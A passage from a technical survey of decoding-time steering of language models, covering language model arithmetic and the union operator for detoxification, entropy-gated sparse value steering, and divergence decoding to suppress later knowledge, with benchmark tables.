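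Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, avoid the growth in total strength by dividing every weight by the sum of the weights. Their basic rule is

log p(x) = (λ₁ log q₁(x) + λ₂ log q₂(x) + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) + constant

where x is the next token and each q is a model or the same model under a different prompt. With positive weights this is the logarithmic opinion pool. It protects fluency, but adding an expert dilutes the others.

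Negative weights behave differently. Let M be the base model and T the same model under a prompt that encourages toxicity. PreAdd, an earlier guidance method, gives M a weight of 1 and T a weight of −0.6. The weights sum to 0.4, so the result is

p(x) ∝ M(x) · [M(x) / T(x)]^1.5

A token that is twice as likely under the toxic prompt becomes 2.8 times less likely, but one that is half as likely becomes 2.8 times more likely even if the base model's probability for it needed no correction.

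Dekoninck and colleagues remove this side effect by replacing T(x) with the larger of M(x) and T(x), which they call the union. Tokens that the toxic prompt doesn't make more likely then keep their probabilities relative to one another. Because only the other tokens are penalised, the weight can be much larger in magnitude. With a weight of −0.96, the weights sum to 0.04, and the ratio M(x)/T(x) is raised to the power 24 for the penalised tokens. A token 10% more likely under the toxic prompt becomes about ten times less likely, and one twice as likely practically disappears.

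They tested these rules by generating replies to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum. Each cell below gives average toxicity followed by perplexity under the unsteered model.

| Method | Llama 2, 13 billion | Pythia, 12 billion | MPT, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 / 13.5 | 0.264 / 22.9 | 0.269 / 19.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 / 14.7 | 0.212 / 24.4 | 0.241 / 20.6 |
| PreAdd | 0.208 / 12.7 | 0.183 / 32.4 | 0.190 / 23.1 |
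| Union | 0.201 / 11.1 | 0.170 / 22.9 | 0.193 / 19.7 |
| Union and classifier | 0.172 / 11.4 | 0.148 / 23.9 | 0.174 / 20.3 |

FUDGE, which multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by a classifier's prediction about the finished text, reduced toxicity modestly while raising perplexity only slightly. The union matched or beat PreAdd on toxicity for two of the three models and had lower perplexity on all three. Adding a classifier as a second expert reduced toxicity further without much loss of fluency. For Llama 2, steered replies had lower perplexity than unsteered ones, which suggests that the text was more predictable but not necessarily better.

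The differences looked smaller when GPT-4 compared replies for toxicity and relevance. It preferred the union to PreAdd in 40% to 41% of cases, preferred PreAdd in 32% to 38%, and called the rest draws.

In a second experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues combined several attributes, including happiness, simplicity, formality and educational content, in a conversational model. They varied one weight at a time while the model completed 1,000 tasks. Most attributes increased smoothly and almost linearly with their share of the total weight. The highest perplexity was 6.2 for the combinations, compared with 4.8 for models prompted with a single attribute. Fluency dropped slightly when the educational classifier had its greatest weight, because that classifier does not measure how well a text reads.

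These results are encouraging for three or four compatible attributes, though fluency was again measured by perplexity. Later work on combining preferences had less uniform results, as when Shi and colleagues blended three trained models in nearly equal proportions.

Adding experts also slows decoding. Dekoninck and colleagues reduce the delay with speculative decoding, using some of the experts to draft tokens and then checking the drafts against the full formula. For a combination that would otherwise need four model runs per token, this cut the average to 1.44 runs and the time per token from 97 to 46 milliseconds. Stronger steering reduces the speedup because fewer drafts pass the check.

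### Instruction-tuned models

Evidence from modern models is limited. Saglam and Kalogerias tested newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but chose versions without safety training because these produce toxic text more readily. They left DExperts and GeDi out of those tests because both depend on components built for GPT-2, which nobody had adapted to the newer models.

Macocco and colleagues compared ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tried to make the models write about a given concept, such as carrots, using prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a network's internal values. When activation steering succeeded on the ordinary models, it damaged their fluency. It barely affected the instruction-tuned models, which stayed fluent but did not write about the concept. Prompts and fine-tuning worked better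 for adding a concept, but activation steering was better at removing toxicity.

These experiments didn't include a product of experts, so they don't show whether changing the logits directly works better on instruction-tuned models. It could, because nothing later in the network can undo the change.

### Steering only the uncertain tokens

An expert can do less damage if it acts only where the base model is undecided. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a value model during decoding to estimate the reward a finished answer will earn.

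1. It calculates the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, a measure of uncertainty.
2. If the entropy is below a threshold, it samples from the base model as usual.
3. If the entropy is above the threshold, it takes the ten most likely tokens, multiplies each probability by exp(β · value), and samples from the result.

The best threshold was usually about 1.0, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens.

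The earlier look-ahead formula, which multiplies each token's probability by V(after the token) / V(before it), helps explain why this can work. A token with a probability of 0.99 largely determines the value before it, so its factor is usually close to one. If that token has a value of 0.5 and the alternatives have a value of 1, perfect steering would lower its probability only from 0.99 to 0.98. An imperfect value model adds mostly noise at such points.

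An important exception is a likely token that rarely leads to success. If it does so only once in a thousand times, perfect steering would cut its probability from 0.99 to 0.09. This could happen when a model assigns high probability to a token that begins an answer to a harmful request, and the entropy test would skip that token. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that low-entropy tokens can have large effects.

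They tested separately whether the models refused harmful requests, gave helpful answers and avoided common misconceptions. Performance usually peaked when the decoder steered 20% to 80% of the tokens. Harmful requests needed more intervention because they left the models more uncertain. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, from 1 to 10, for samples of 100 answers.

| Model and test | Base model | Every token | Uncertain tokens | Official instruction-tuned model |
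|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, general requests | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, general requests | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, general requests | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

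Sparse steering worked about as well as steering every token, and clearly better only for the larger Qwen model on general requests. The reduction in computation is more certain. When the value model is as large as the base model, steering every token takes about ten times the computation of ordinary decoding, and steering only a fifth of the tokens removes most of that extra work. Sparse steering also worked at higher values of the steering strength β, which sometimes made the Qwen models' general answers much worse when the decoder steered every token.

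Steering didn't make up for a weak base model. The unsteered Llama models repeated themselves far more than the Qwen models did, and the steered versions stayed well behind the official instruction-tuned model. Hu and colleagues also steered models that were already instruction-tuned, with smaller improvements. They evaluated outputs mainly with a reward model from the same family as the one used to train the value model. GPT-4o is a more independent check, but its single rating mixes safety, usefulness and style, so a gain in one could hide a loss in another.

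### Removing later knowledge

*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* uses a method called divergence decoding to suppress knowledge, instead of a style, in a larger instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 27B. Someone testing an investment strategy on 2015 data needs a model that doesn't know what happened in 2016. Retraining a large model without the later data would be very expensive, so the method multiplies the large model's probabilities by the ratio of two small models' probabilities. One small model is trained on information to keep and the other on information to forget.

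The researchers collected 41 company takeovers that the large model had memorized and a 4-billion-parameter version mostly had not. They split the deals into two groups and trained the small models to forget one group and keep the other. They then asked the large model which companies a buyer might consider acquiring in the following year. Steering significantly reduced how often the large model named the real targets from the group that the small models were trained to forget.

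Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 77.9% to 77.6% at a strength of 2. The formula implies a small loss, because two models that differ only in what they know about takeovers should agree on most exam questions. The version that bans tokens outright lowered accuracy to 75.1% when it banned 250 at each step.

The small instruction-tuned models easily lost their ability to follow instructions during training, so the researchers trained them on questions and answers that the large model had written. MMLU is a poor measure of fluency, since a model can choose the right option after giving a clumsy explanation.
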